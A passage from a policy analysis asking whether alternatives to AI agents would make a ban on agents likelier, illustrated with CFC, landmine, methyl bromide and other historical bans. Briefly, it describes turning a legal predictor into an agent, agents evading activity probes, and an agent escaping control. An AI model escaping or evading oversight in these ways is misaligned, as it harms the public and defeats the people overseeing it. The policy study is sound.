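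The overhang makes a ban on agents harder to enforce. Training a capable agent from scratch takes a large data centre, which inspectors can find, but someone can turn a legal predictor into an agent by adding a loop with ordinary software. Breaking the ban also becomes more profitable, because the resulting agent is more capable and law-abiding competitors don't have agents.

Suppose an illegal agent would earn a company $50 million, with an 80% chance of a $100 million fine. The expected fine is $80 million, so the company obeys the law. If a strong predictor raises the earnings to $90 million and lowers the chance of the fine to 20%, the expected fine is $20 million. The fine would have to exceed $450 million to deter the company.

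Lawmakers have less reason to pass a ban they cannot enforce. If non-agentic systems cut the ban's cost by 60%, but also reduced the harm it prevented from 100% to less than 40%, the ban would prevent less harm relative to its cost than before.

Developers could reduce the problem by offering the predictor only through an online service that blocks dangerous requests and checks for long runs of planning questions. This would stop working if they published the model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) or someone stole them. The ceilings on agency that Boddy and Joseph propose might also fail, because probes of a model's internal activity could miss an agent that keeps its goal and memory in separate software.

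The overhang argument is weaker now that companies sell capable agents and anyone can build one around an ordinary language model. Scientist AI would add to the problem only if it planned better than the language models that remained legal and people could use it without its guardrail.

### Rivals outside the ban

A country that bans agents on its own also has to worry about countries that keep them. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that governments are unwilling to regulate because they think stopping their own companies would give rivals an advantage. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio warns of “catastrophic risks” of agentic AI* quotes him as saying that Canadian companies would very likely lose out if the United States and China had the most powerful AI and Canada did not.

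Let R be what a country loses each year because its rivals still have agents. A ban then costs (1 − a)C + R. If R is $80 billion, an alternative with *a* = 0.6 lowers the total from $180 billion to $120 billion. A government that puts the harm at $111 billion or less will reject the ban with or without the alternative, so the alternative may make no difference to the decision even if it is good enough for domestic use.

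Rivalry alone can cancel the effect of the research but cannot reverse it, because a ban still costs less with the alternative than without it. The effect turns negative if the research also strengthens the rivals. Suppose LawZero published its designs and foreign companies used them to build better agents, raising R to $150 billion. The ban would then cost $190 billion, more than it did before the research.

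The size of R depends on what the law forbids. A ban on using agents within a country would apply to foreign suppliers too, so local companies would not lose domestic customers to them. But local companies would still lose sales abroad, and the country's armed forces would face opponents with agents. A national ban would prevent only part of the harm, because a foreign agent that escaped control could do damage anywhere.

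Bengio proposes a coalition of countries that would agree to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits, and not use it to dominate others. Members would verify one another's compliance. Each new member would reduce R for the other members, though R could remain large if the most threatening rival did not join.

He also expects Scientist AI to be more capable than current systems because it would reason better. If he is right, a country might lose nothing by requiring it. But the early evidence will come from small models, since one of the first experiments he proposes would use models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. And if the law banned all agents, the non-agentic version would have to match foreign agents without acting on its own.

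### The sign of the effect

Let *e* be the share of the remaining harm that a ban would prevent. A government that weighs costs against harm will ban agents when

e(1 − g)H > (1 − a)C + R.

On theory alone, the research could raise the chance of a ban, lower it or leave it unchanged. An example is the government in the table, with a 10% chance of a ban before the research, no loss to rivals and an alternative that replaces 60% of agents' benefits. The chance of a ban rises to 44% if guardrails remove 20% of the perceived harm and a ban would prevent 80% of the rest. It falls to zero if guardrails remove 40% of the harm and a ban would prevent 60% of the rest.

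## Case history: the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals

The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) is the most famous worldwide ban on a useful technology. CFCs are cheap, stable, non-toxic and non-flammable, and by the 1970s manufacturers were using them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans, foams and cleaning solvents. Governments agreed to cut them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and within five years had agreed to end their production. A popular explanation for the agreement is that companies already had substitutes, which would support developing alternatives to AI agents before a ban. But the ban may instead have led companies to develop the substitutes.

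### From a hypothesis to a ban

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. More ultraviolet light would cause more skin cancer and cataracts. Spray cans were the largest use of CFCs at the time and the easiest to change, since pump sprays and roll-on deodorants did the same job. Johnson Wax, a consumer products company, stopped using CFC propellants in 1975, and others followed. In 1977 Congress passed a ban on CFC aerosols that took effect the next year.

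Refrigerators and air conditioners needed new chemicals. DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity, had identified several candidates by the late 1970s. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that all of them proved too toxic or too costly. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limits on the remaining uses, but industry blocked them. The Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, was hostile to regulation, and new scientific reports lowered the predicted loss of ozone from 10–15% to 2–4%. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

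In 1985, British scientists discovered that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Researchers disagreed about the cause, but the idea of a "hole" in the sky frightened the public. DuPont endorsed an international limit on emissions in September 1986, and a year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol. According to Resources for the Future's *Negotiating Agreements on Global Change*, developed countries had to freeze production at 1986 levels from 1989 and then reduce it. The final target was a 50% cut by 1998.

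In March 1988, a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments replaced the 50% cut with a full phase-out in amendments agreed in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992. The economist Eugenie Dugoua calculates in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2023) that production and consumption fell by more than 80% within a decade of the treaty.

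### Spray cans before refrigerators

A tonne of CFCs does about the same damage whether it escapes from a spray can or a refrigerator, but the United States banned CFCs in spray cans twelve years before it agreed to end their use in refrigerators. The political scientist Roger Pielke explains in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that Congress began with "nonessential uses", for which substitutes were readily available, and put off the rest. This is the best evidence for the cost-driven view in this case history, because the two uses did similar harm per tonne but differed in how much they cost to give up.

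European governments could have done the same, since pump sprays worked equally well in Europe, but most refused. Germany called for a ban across the European Community and failed to get one. A cheap substitute made the aerosol ban easy to pass where politicians already wanted it, but was not enough to persuade the rest.

*The Technological Egg and Regulatory Chicken* (2011) quotes Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, as saying that the early bans temporarily cut world consumption of CFCs by 30% and showed sceptical governments that controls were feasible, at least for spray cans. The bans also left American producers with more factories than they needed, and Maxwell and Briscoe found that the real price of CFCs then stayed flat for more than a decade. By 1986 DuPont no longer earned much from the CFCs it was defending.

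### What companies had before the treaty

Pielke argues that progress on substitutes made the treaty easier to reach. DuPont identified HFC-134a, later the leading replacement, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. It applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives just before and after the treaty was signed. In 1988 the head of its CFC division spoke of "a billion-pound market". Pielke's 2012 article for Dialogue Earth, *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, ended by recommending "technology first" for climate change because it had worked for ozone. The later essay gives a more balanced account, in which technology enabled political action "and vice versa".

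Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. DuPont's remark about the market came after the treaty, so it can't show what the company wanted beforehand. The 1980 patent covered a manufacturing process, not a product that customers could buy, and DuPont abandoned the research at about the same time.

Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on profit. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, and few companies had the skill to make them. But customers would not pay that much while CFCs were legal, so DuPont needed governments to create the market, which made it a bootlegger in Yandle's sense. Maxwell and Briscoe call DuPont's decision to support international regulation the critical moment in the controversy, though they also credit the ozone hole and the threat of stricter American rules.

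Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, thinks this gets the order wrong. In a reply published by Grist in 2011, he says that companies made the decisive advances after governments had agreed to the 50% cut, and because of it. Any competent chemist could have listed the likely replacements in 1974, but nobody had proved that they would work in particular machines at a tolerable price. Those breakthroughs began in early 1988. Parson also points out that American producers had endorsed something like a freeze, but protested loudly against a 50% cut throughout the negotiations.

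Parson's one concession is that a more hopeful interpretation of what DuPont said about substitutes helped the negotiations "a little". When the EPA asked DuPont in mid-1986 what it knew about alternatives, the company repeated its message of 1979. In Parson's paraphrase, substitutes were possible in principle but had serious problems, would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and needed ten years of research. In 1979 most people had taken this to mean that the search was close to hopeless. In 1986, after what Parson calls "skilful spinning" by environmental campaigners and EPA officials, most people took it to mean that some of the substitutes would probably work, given several years and a higher price.

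DuPont's position statement of September 1986 fits parts of both accounts. DuPont wrote that alternatives could be on sale in volume in "roughly five years" if someone provided the necessary incentives, which neither the market nor regulators had done. That is half the time in Parson's paraphrase, so the company's message had become more hopeful. But DuPont asked only for a limit on emissions and saw no immediate danger at current levels. Governments then signed the treaty, though the main substitutes were no closer. When DuPont announced its exit eighteen months after the statement, company officials still put alternatives for refrigeration at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

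Wider limits on CFCs failed in 1980 and succeeded in 1987, although the technology had hardly changed. The main change was in the perceived harm. The ozone hole had appeared, and the EPA found in a 1987 analysis that the benefits of controls, mainly from avoided cancers, far exceeded the costs to industry. Luck also played a part. Dugoua recounts that Ronald Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, unexpectedly overruled his own administration to approve the treaty. Britain, the main opponent in Europe, had also just given up the presidency of the European Community.

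Better substitutes therefore cannot explain the treaty's timing, though substitutes could still have been necessary. The EPA's cost estimate would have been much higher if chemists had known of no way to cool a refrigerator without CFCs. Pielke quotes the political scientist Karen Litfin, who wrote that in many people's minds "without the promise of substitutes there could be no regulation".

Pielke also objects that if Parson is right, companies solved the problem in about three years, so it must have been technologically trivial. But Parson does not say that they started from nothing. Both writers agree that companies had a list of promising chemicals before the treaty but had not yet shown that these would work in most applications. They disagree largely about whether that counts as having a substitute.

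### Patents before and after 1987

Dugoua tested the order of events statistically in a 2025 study in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*. The study follows 14 molecules that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. Dugoua searched the full text of scientific articles and the summaries of American patents for every known name of each molecule, and found 1,926 articles and 3,270 patents that mentioned at least one. Before 1987 there were few of either, and the number of patents was not growing. After 1987, the number of patents was 551% higher on average, and the number of articles was 594% higher.

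Chemical research might have been expanding anyway, so Dugoua compared the substitutes with similar molecules that the treaty did not affect. These were hazardous air pollutants such as benzene and formaldehyde, which have comparable industrial uses but are unrelated to ozone depletion. The first method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in how often patents and articles mentioned the substitutes with the change for the 28 pollutants whose trends were closest to theirs before 1987. Before the treaty, a typical substitute appeared in 5.4 patents a year. Afterward, it appeared in about 21 more a year than the comparison predicts, a rise of almost 400%. Articles rose by 576%.

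A weakness of this method is that it counts a patent several times if it names several substitutes, as more than a third do. The second method, synthetic control, counts each patent once. It combines the pollutants into a weighted mixture that matches the substitutes as a group up to 1985, then measures how far the two diverge after that. On this measure, the treaty added 84 patents a year between 1988 and 1992, a rise of 135%, and 49 articles a year up to 1995, a rise of 177%.

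The figures differ in two earlier versions of the study, *International Environmental Agreements and Directed Technological Change* (Dugoua 2018) and *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua 2021).

| Version | Patents, difference-in-differences | Articles, difference-in-differences | Patents, synthetic control | Articles, synthetic control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | +546% | +95% | +144% | +189% |
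| 2021 | +400% | +500% | +135% | +180% |
| 2023 | almost +400% | +576% (500% in the summary) | +135% | +177% |

Between the 2018 and 2023 versions, the synthetic control results barely changed, but the difference-in-differences estimate for articles grew sixfold. The 2018 version tracked the molecules to 2000 and used 171 pollutants, while the 2023 version stops earlier and uses the 28 closest matches, which may explain some of the change. The safest reading is that patents on substitutes rose to a little over twice what they would otherwise have been.

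Patent applications suggest that companies had not invented the substitutes earlier and kept them secret. If they had, they would have hurried to patent them once the treaty created a market, before a competitor did. Dugoua found that monthly patent applications rose gradually, with no early spike. Patents mentioning HFC-134a went from about one a year before 1987 to about 30 a year by the end of the decade. Of the 566 firms that patented work on substitutes after 1987, 87% had never done so before. Parson traces the story of a secret DuPont breakthrough to a 1993 article based on interviews with executives at ICI, DuPont's British rival.

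Within weeks of the treaty, DuPont and another American producer, Allied, applied for a few patents that later inventors cited heavily. The two companies probably had a head start on some technologies, which fits Pielke's evidence about DuPont's patents. But both applied for most of their patents after 1989.

The treaty's effect is harder to separate from the effect of the science. The rise in patents becomes statistically significant only in 1989, after the panel's report and DuPont's exit, and no comparable scare affected the other pollutants. Dugoua tested for consumer pressure by looking at six substitutes with only industrial uses, such as precision cleaning. Patents on almost all of these rose sharply too. This makes consumer pressure an unlikely explanation, but companies may have read the new science as a sign that stricter laws were coming with or without the treaty. The estimates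 also include the effects of the 1990 and 1992 amendments and the national laws that followed.

The study measures how regulation affected substitutes. Its more important limit, for a funder, is that it doesn't measure whether substitutes made regulation more likely. Patenting was flat before 1987, so it is very unlikely that a burst of invention produced the treaty. But the patent record doesn't show how the negotiations would have gone if nobody had known of any possible substitutes.

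### How a 50% cut became a ban

Barrett's theory predicts that countries will sign a treaty when it requires little of them, and many people cite the Montreal Protocol as an example. Dugoua accepts that the first treaty was modest but argues that it made the next one cheaper. Companies could achieve the early cuts by recycling CFCs, using them more efficiently and switching to existing chemicals in a few products. Eliminating the remaining CFC use looked expensive in 1987. The treaty then started a feedback loop between phase-outs and research, which Barrett also describes, and by 1990 a full phase-out looked affordable.

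Suppose, with invented numbers, that each half of CFC use does $5 billion of harm a year. Eliminating the first half would cost $2 billion a year, and eliminating the second half would cost $10 billion. Governments would agree to a 50% cut but refuse a ban. If research prompted by the cut then lowered the cost of eliminating the second half to $4 billion, they would agree to the ban, even though their view of the harm had not changed.

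Governments' view of the harm did change, because the evidence against CFCs became much stronger in 1988. Falling costs and rising fear both pushed governments towards a ban, and nobody has separated the two effects. The first cut also had to be binding. The protocol restricted CFC trade with countries that stayed outside it and threatened to ban products made with CFCs, so companies could expect the CFC market to shrink. The earlier aerosol bans, which companies could satisfy with existing products, had not led to more patents on the 14 molecules.

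Many of the solutions came from companies that used CFCs rather than those that made them. Electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning, or found ways to skip the cleaning step, before DuPont could sell them a replacement solvent. *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, Parson's article in Issues in Science and Technology, credits the treaty's expert panels, which brought in people from industry to work out what each sector could do without. According to the World Resources Institute's *Ozone Protection in the United States*, many American industries gave up CFCs faster or more cheaply than they had expected.

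### The promise of a substitute

In 1987 governments acted on a forecast that substitutes would arrive in about five years. If politicians treated AI the same way, non-agentic systems could affect the chance of a restriction before they were finished. Evidence that these systems could take over important work within a few years might be enough, and spending money to perfect them before a ban might do little to make the ban more likely.

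Someone would have to make the forecast believable. Parson says in a set of workshop slides, *Environmental Regulation and Technological Innovation* (2011), that until 1985 the CFC makers controlled the authoritative information about alternatives, so campaigners could not show that cuts were feasible. Companies that sell agents have a similar reason to be pessimistic about replacing them. LawZero does not have that conflict of interest, though it has its own interest in sounding optimistic. Its demonstrations could give lawmakers a second opinion, which they lacked on CFCs for more than a decade.

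The CFC case also suggests that substitutes do more to make a restriction stricter than to get it started. Suppose there is a 30% chance that governments will impose some binding limit on agents, and a one-in-three chance that such a limit will grow into a ban, which makes the chance of a ban 10%. If good alternatives raised the second figure to one in two without changing the first, the chance of a ban would rise to 15%. A funder who considered only whether alternatives could start a restriction would miss this gain. However, much of it might arrive without the grant, because a binding limit would give companies their own reason to develop alternatives.

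AI companies would probably resist restrictions more than DuPont did. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue in 1986, and the company expected to sell the replacements to the same customers at a higher price. The customers could afford the increase because the chemical was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. A company that has built its business around agents would have far more to lose.

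## Case histories: other bans, with and without a substitute

CFC negotiators learned of the ozone hole and the promise of substitutes at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to their agreement. Five other products offer clearer contrasts. Governments restricted some without a crisis and others before a full replacement existed.

| Decision | Was there a shock? | What could the substitute do at the time? | Outcome |
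|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, United States, 1926 | Yes, deaths at a refinery | Alcohol blends did the same job | No ban |
| Leaded petrol, United States, 1973–96 | No | Replace lead at a modest cost | Gradual cuts, then a ban |
| Methyl bromide (a farm fumigant), 1997 | No new one | Replace most uses, though farmers disagreed | Ban from 2005, with exemptions for over a decade |
| Animal-tested cosmetics, European Union, 2013 | No | Replace the simpler tests only | Ban on schedule |
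| Nuclear power, Germany, 2011 | Yes, the Fukushima accident | Replace some output at once and the rest over a decade | Last reactors closed in 2023 |
| Anti-personnel landmines, 1997 | No single event | Little for armies that relied on mines | 122 countries signed, but not the United States, Russia or China |

Four of the five restrictions came without a new shock, and the one on landmines had no single triggering event. Four also came before a full substitute existed or before users accepted that one did. In 1926, American officials had both a shock and a substitute but let sales continue.

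### Leaded petrol

Tetraethyl lead stops fuel from igniting too early in an engine. American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, although engineers at General Motors knew that blending in alcohol also worked. In October 1924, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning and dozens fell ill. New York City and New Jersey banned the fuel, and the manufacturer later suspended sales.

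Thomas Midgley, the engineer who discovered the additive, said in 1925 that no other known material could replace it, though he had earlier promoted alcohol blends. In January 1926 a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed. As with CFCs before 1985, the companies selling the product had the most influence over what officials believed about alternatives. Nobody could patent alcohol, so no company stood to gain as much from promoting it. A freely available Scientist AI could have the same problem.

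Restrictions on leaded petrol finally came because of a different technology, the catalytic converter. Carmakers fitted converters from the 1975 model year to meet new limits on exhaust fumes, and lead ruins them, so the EPA made large petrol stations sell unleaded fuel. It also ordered refiners to cut lead to protect public health. In 1985, after finding that the benefits would far exceed the costs, it lowered the limit on lead by about 90%, and a complete ban for road vehicles followed in 1996.

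By 1985 most American drivers could buy unleaded petrol at their local station, which must have made the stricter limit easier to defend than it would have been in 1926. But other countries had access to the same refining methods and took far longer to phase out leaded petrol. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

### Cosmetics testing and nuclear power

In 1993 the European Union decided to ban animal-tested cosmetics from 1998, but it postponed the ban twice because too few alternative tests were ready. A 2003 law set new deadlines, the last of which was March 2013 for the tests that were hardest to replace, such as those for harm to unborn offspring or harm from repeated doses. In 2011 an expert review found that full replacements for these tests would not be ready in time. The European Commission could have proposed another delay, but it let the ban take effect,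 partly because it thought a delay would weaken the incentive to develop the missing tests.

The lack of a substitute therefore delayed the ban in the 1990s but not in 2013. One reason may be that the ban made companies give up only some new ingredients. They could go on selling products whose ingredients they had tested before the deadline. The ban also had gaps. In 2023 the EU's General Court confirmed that chemical safety law could still require animal tests on cosmetic ingredients.

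Germany gave up much more. Its reactors supplied about 22% of its electricity in 2010, and that autumn Angela Merkel's government extended their lives by an average of 12 years. The Fukushima accident began on 11 March 2011, and within days Merkel ordered the oldest reactors to shut down. In June parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022. Merkel told parliament that Fukushima had changed her view of nuclear power. The alternatives had not changed since the autumn, so the reversal must have come from perceived harm and from politics. The Greens, who had always opposed nuclear power, won a state election in the heartland of Merkel's party two weeks after the accident.

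Still, alternatives may have affected which countries reacted this way. An ethics commission that Merkel appointed concluded that Germany could leave nuclear power within a decade because less risky sources of energy existed. After the same accident, France kept its reactors, which supplied about three-quarters of its electricity. The mixed model predicts this difference, since leaving nuclear power was easier for Germany. But Germany also had a much stronger anti-nuclear movement, and an earlier government had already passed a phase-out law in 2002.

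Coal and gas replaced part of the lost output while renewable energy grew. The law survived the severe energy crisis that followed Russia's cuts to gas supplies in 2022. The government kept the last three reactors open for only an extra three and a half months, then closed them in April 2023.

### Methyl bromide

Farmers use methyl bromide to kill soil pests before planting strawberries and tomatoes, but it destroys ozone. *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau, 2010) reports that ending its use by 2001 would have cut excess chlorine in the atmosphere by 13%, more than any other step still available. In 1997 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed that industrialised countries would phase it out by 2005, except for "critical" uses.

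The treaty's expert committee reported in 1998 that alternatives existed for 95% of uses, and in 2003 that they were technically and economically viable for all strawberry and tomato production. The United States still asked for large exemptions, and warned the other members that a refusal could "shatter the fragile coalition" at home that let it cooperate with international bodies. According to the campaign group PAN North America, sixteen countries received exemptions for 16,050 tonnes in 2005, including 9,500 for the United States.

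Gareau traces much of the difference to the rules. To keep using CFCs, a company had to show that the use was critical for health, safety or the functioning of society. For methyl bromide, a government only had to find that going without it would cause "a significant market disruption". California's growers feared losing sales to China and Europe. Studies that supported the phase-out found it worthwhile for society as a whole, while research partly funded by the California Strawberry Commission focused on losses to growers. The exemptions were based on growers' losses, so a low cost to society was not enough to prevent them.

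The makers of methyl bromide also had no plans to market an alternative, whereas DuPont could hope to profit from replacing CFCs. The methyl bromide producers sat on the expert committee and fought to have it report that no alternatives existed. Yandle's theory predicts such resistance when a ban has no bootlegger, meaning no company that would profit from it. An expert panel on replacing AI agents could face the same obstruction if its members included companies that sold only agents.

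The growers may have been partly right. Vegetable Growers News' *Phase-Out Continues; Critical Use Exemptions Continue* (2007) reported that many producers of tomatoes, peppers and strawberries could not find good alternatives. A method that works on a test plot can fail in different soil, and the farmer bears the loss if it does. The case for acting quickly had also weakened a little, because scientists had lowered their estimate of the chemical's power to destroy ozone from 0.7 to 0.4 on the treaty's scale. So economics may explain less of the contrast with CFCs than Gareau suggests.

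The dispute over substitutes delayed the phase-out by about a decade but didn't stop it. American exemptions fell to a little over 5,000 tonnes in 2007, and by 2016, according to EPA's *Methyl Bromide*, only California strawberry growers and producers of dry-cured pork still had them.

### Landmines

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes close. In the mid-1990s mines were killing or maiming more than 25,000 people a year, many of them civilians in countries where the fighting had ended. Campaigners used this steady toll to build support for a ban, and 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty in December 1997.

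Many of the countries that signed the landmine treaty had little to give up. Elenius (2012), in *The Norm Against Anti-Personnel Landmines*, notes that Canada, Belgium and Germany were not using such mines when the treaty came onto the agenda. The Red Cross had also challenged the belief that armies needed them. Its 1996 study, *Anti-Personnel Landmines*, examined conflicts since 1940 and concluded that mines had little or no effect on the outcome. Senior officers from several countries unanimously endorsed this conclusion. The study made a ban seem like a smaller sacrifice, without anyone inventing a substitute. Someone who wanted to make restrictions on AI agents easier to accept could likewise study where agents add little of value, which might cost much less than building a replacement.

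The United States did rely on mines. In *Remarks by the President on Land Mines* (White House, 1997), Bill Clinton explained why he would not sign the treaty banning them. He said mines would slow an attack by North Korea, whose army of one million was 27 miles from Seoul and faced about 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies. Clinton had asked the other countries for time to develop alternatives and for permission to keep American antitank mines, but did not get enough support for either. He ordered the Pentagon to find replacements by 2003, or by 2006 for Korea.

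According to the Arms Control Association, Clinton pledged in 1998 that the United States would sign the Mine Ban Treaty by 2006 if the Pentagon could identify and field suitable alternatives. In *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, he put the budget for the search at $970 million. This was close to a direct test of the funder's argument, because a major power had promised to accept a ban once it had a substitute.

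The substitute for antipersonnel mines arrived late and could replace only some of their uses. The National Research Council's *Alternative Technologies to Replace Antipersonnel Landmines* (2001) concluded that one planned system could match or beat existing mines against soldiers on foot by 2006. A human operator would decide when to fire, which made the weapon legal under the treaty. But the report found that nothing was likely to fully replace "mixed" systems by then. These systems use antipersonnel mines to stop soldiers from clearing a path through antitank mines. In early 2002 the Pentagon said it would miss the deadline.

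The Army named the operator-controlled system Spider. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, found that Spider worked in 15 of 16 trial missions in May 2010 but was hard to keep running. Of 43 new control units, 22 disabled themselves although nobody had tampered with them. A platoon could use 86 disposable batteries, costing $2,400, in 60 hours. The Army expected its first operational systems in April 2011, five years after Clinton's deadline.

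By then Clinton's pledge had lapsed, and the Bush administration had backed away from it. In 2014 Barack Obama adopted the treaty's main rules everywhere except Korea (The White House, *Changes to U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Policy*, 2014). The Trump administration cancelled the limits in 2020, when Vic Mercado, a Pentagon official, said they had left the military with "a critical capability gap". Joe Biden restored most of them in 2022. In December 2025 the Department of War (2025) removed them again, with no geographic limits on use. Spider may have helped Obama go as far as he did, but it did not bring the United States into the treaty.

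American forces had another alternative to long-lasting mines, and it probably made a full ban less likely. Since the 1970s they had developed mines that destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. Clinton said that, as far as he knew, these had never killed or maimed a civilian. Because it had these mines, the United States could give up most of its long-lasting ones and argue that the rest of the treaty was unnecessary. Mercado and the 2025 memo both used self-destruction to justify keeping mines. A guardrail for AI agents could likewise make a full ban on agents less likely.

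### Finland joins and leaves

Finland had planned to join the Mine Ban Treaty in 2006 but postponed joining to 2012. A parliamentary committee explained that the country needed time to secure replacement weapons and the funding for them, which opponents estimated at €300 million. Elenius counted the arguments members of parliament made between 2001 and 2011. Supporters appealed to other countries' behaviour, Finland's reputation or its past commitments 41 times, and to humanitarian concerns 17 times. Elenius concludes that the parties on the right would probably never have accepted the treaty without peer pressure. Politicians' public reasons can differ from their real ones, but replacements seem to have affected when Finland joined more than whether it did.

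Finland also stayed out of the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor says officials cited the cost of replacing these weapons, along with security concerns. So Finland took the cost of replacement seriously even though it felt strong pressure to conform.

By 2015 Finland had destroyed more than a million mines. In 2025 it gave notice that it was leaving the Ottawa landmine treaty, and its withdrawal took effect in January 2026. The government cited the country's defence needs in a worse security environment (Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland, *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention*, 2025). Finland's replacement weapons still worked, but Russia had invaded Ukraine. According to The Barents Observer, the Finnish military wanted mines to slow an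 attacker and thought them simple enough for conscripts to use. SaferGlobe (2025), a Finnish think tank, said that other technologies could not replace the threat of mines, because an enemy must slow down to check for them even where there are none.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland also left the treaty. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), and Finland plans to start making a million mines in 2028. The treaty still has 162 members, 157 of which report having no stockpile, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). In the earlier model, the five departures came from a rise in R, the loss a country suffers because its rivals keep what it has given up. The substitute was good enough for peacetime but did not keep these countries in the treaty once they feared an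 invasion.

### How closely landmines resemble AI agents

Landmines are the closest of these cases to AI agents. According to the National Research Council, armies use mines because they can delay or kill an enemy "autonomously" and at a safe distance. The legal substitute returns the decision to a person, as a non-agentic AI would. It also has a disadvantage similar to that of non-agentic AI, because the operator adds new vulnerabilities. The main holdout from the ban cited military need, and governments would probably do the same with agents.

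The legal and illegal versions also differed very little. The Pentagon considered giving the new system a "battlefield override switch", software that would let it fire without an operator. With the switch on, the substitute would have become a mine again. The National Research Council recommended writing two sets of software so that the president could decide later whether to comply with the treaty. The Army eventually left the autonomous mode out of Spider. A predictor would be just as easy to convert into an agent. The treaty's members would have had trouble checking which software a weapon was running, and inspectors of AI systems would have the same trouble.

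The comparison is weaker in other respects. Mines have almost no civilian use, whereas a ban on agents could cost businesses many billions of dollars a year. Agents could also matter much more in war than mines, which the Red Cross study found had rarely affected the outcome. Both differences suggest agents would be harder to ban. But mines mostly hurt people far from the countries that made them, while an agent that escaped control could harm its own developers and their government. Governments therefore have a selfish reason to restrict agents, which they did not have with mines.

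A ban on agents might also exempt the armed forces. In that case the methyl bromide ban could be the better guide, because resistance would come from companies afraid of losing business to foreign competitors that still used agents. The main danger would be exemptions for companies, since a law that let them keep any agent whose loss would cause "market disruption" might restrict very little at first.

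### What these comparisons cannot show

Most of these cases are well known because a ban happened. Suppose there are 200 harmful products, 180 with a substitute and 20 without, and governments ban one in ten of each group. They would ban 18 products with a substitute and 2 without. Someone who studied only those 20 bans would find substitutes in 90% of them and might conclude that substitutes cause bans, though in this example substitutes had no effect. The 1926 decision not to ban leaded petrol is useful here, but one such case cannot correct the bias.

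As with CFCs, the prospect of a ban prompted some of the work on substitutes. The National Research Council wrote that without the Mine Ban Treaty, nobody would have commissioned its study of alternatives, and the European Commission kept its deadline for the cosmetics ban partly to encourage new tests.

Another weakness is that the answers in the table are matters of judgement. The treaty's experts thought methyl bromide was replaceable, but many farmers disagreed. Germany had enough power stations to close some reactors at once, but not all. Knowing that a ban succeeded also makes it easy to call its substitute "ready". With only six decisions, changing one or two answers could change the pattern.

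Most of these products gave no lasting advantage to a country that kept them. American drivers lost nothing if Algerians still used leaded petrol, and German power companies did not need reactors just because France had them. Landmines and methyl bromide are the exceptions, because soldiers and strawberry growers feared rivals who would keep using them. These two bans also had the most trouble with holdouts, exemptions or withdrawals. AI agents would probably give a similar advantage, so a funder should weigh these two cases more heavily.

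## Statistical studies: do cheaper alternatives lead to stricter rules?

Statistical studies can include industries where governments did not tighten the rules, which case histories of famous bans leave out. They can also cover hundreds of small decisions instead of six large ones. The best evidence comes from pollution control, because governments have tightened pollution rules many times and patents give a rough count of new ways to comply.

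### Which caused which?

If a study finds that industries with more patents on clean technology also face stricter rules, either could have caused the other. Cheaper technology may have persuaded regulators to tighten the rules, as the funder hopes, or the rules may have given companies a reason to invent, as Dugoua found for the ozone treaty.

The second explanation could account for the whole pattern. If each new rule prompts two patents and nothing else affects patenting, every industry will have twice as many patents as rules, even if regulators never consider patents. Checking which came first does not show which caused the other, because companies often start inventing when they expect a rule.

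Economists therefore look for an "instrument", something that changes the amount of innovation and affects the rules only through that change. If the rules tighten when the instrument raises innovation, innovation is probably the cause. Few studies have used this method to test whether innovation leads to stricter rules.

### Patents and toxic emissions in 127 industries

In *Does Induced Innovation Create an Environmental Policy Multiplier?*, Carrión-Flores and Innes (2007) tested both whether stricter rules lead to more innovation and whether innovation leads to stricter rules. They followed 127 American manufacturing industries from 1989 to 2002 and counted successful patent applications in fields such as air pollution, hazardous waste and recycling, which averaged about 20 a year per industry. They had no good measure of how strict the rules were, so they treated lower toxic emissions,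 as reported by factories to the EPA, as a sign of stricter rules.

Their first equation explains an industry's emissions. In the main version it is roughly:

Emissions = 0.72 × last year's emissions − 0.10 × recent yearly patents + other factors

The other factors include sales, research spending and the age of equipment. In the second equation, patents depend on the emissions that companies expect, last year's emissions and similar features of the industry.

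The instrument in the first equation is the number of patents unrelated to the environment. An industry in an inventive period tends to get more patents of both kinds, but a new patent on a hinge, for example, gives regulators no reason to tighten rules on toxic emissions. The instruments in the second equation are measures of enforcement three years earlier, such as the number of actions against companies that broke clean air laws. Enforcement should reduce emissions, and the study assumes that it affects patenting only through that reduction.

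The first instrument has a weakness. An inventive industry might design products that need less solvent, which would cut emissions without any environmental patent. Controlling for sales and research spending reduces this problem but may not remove it.

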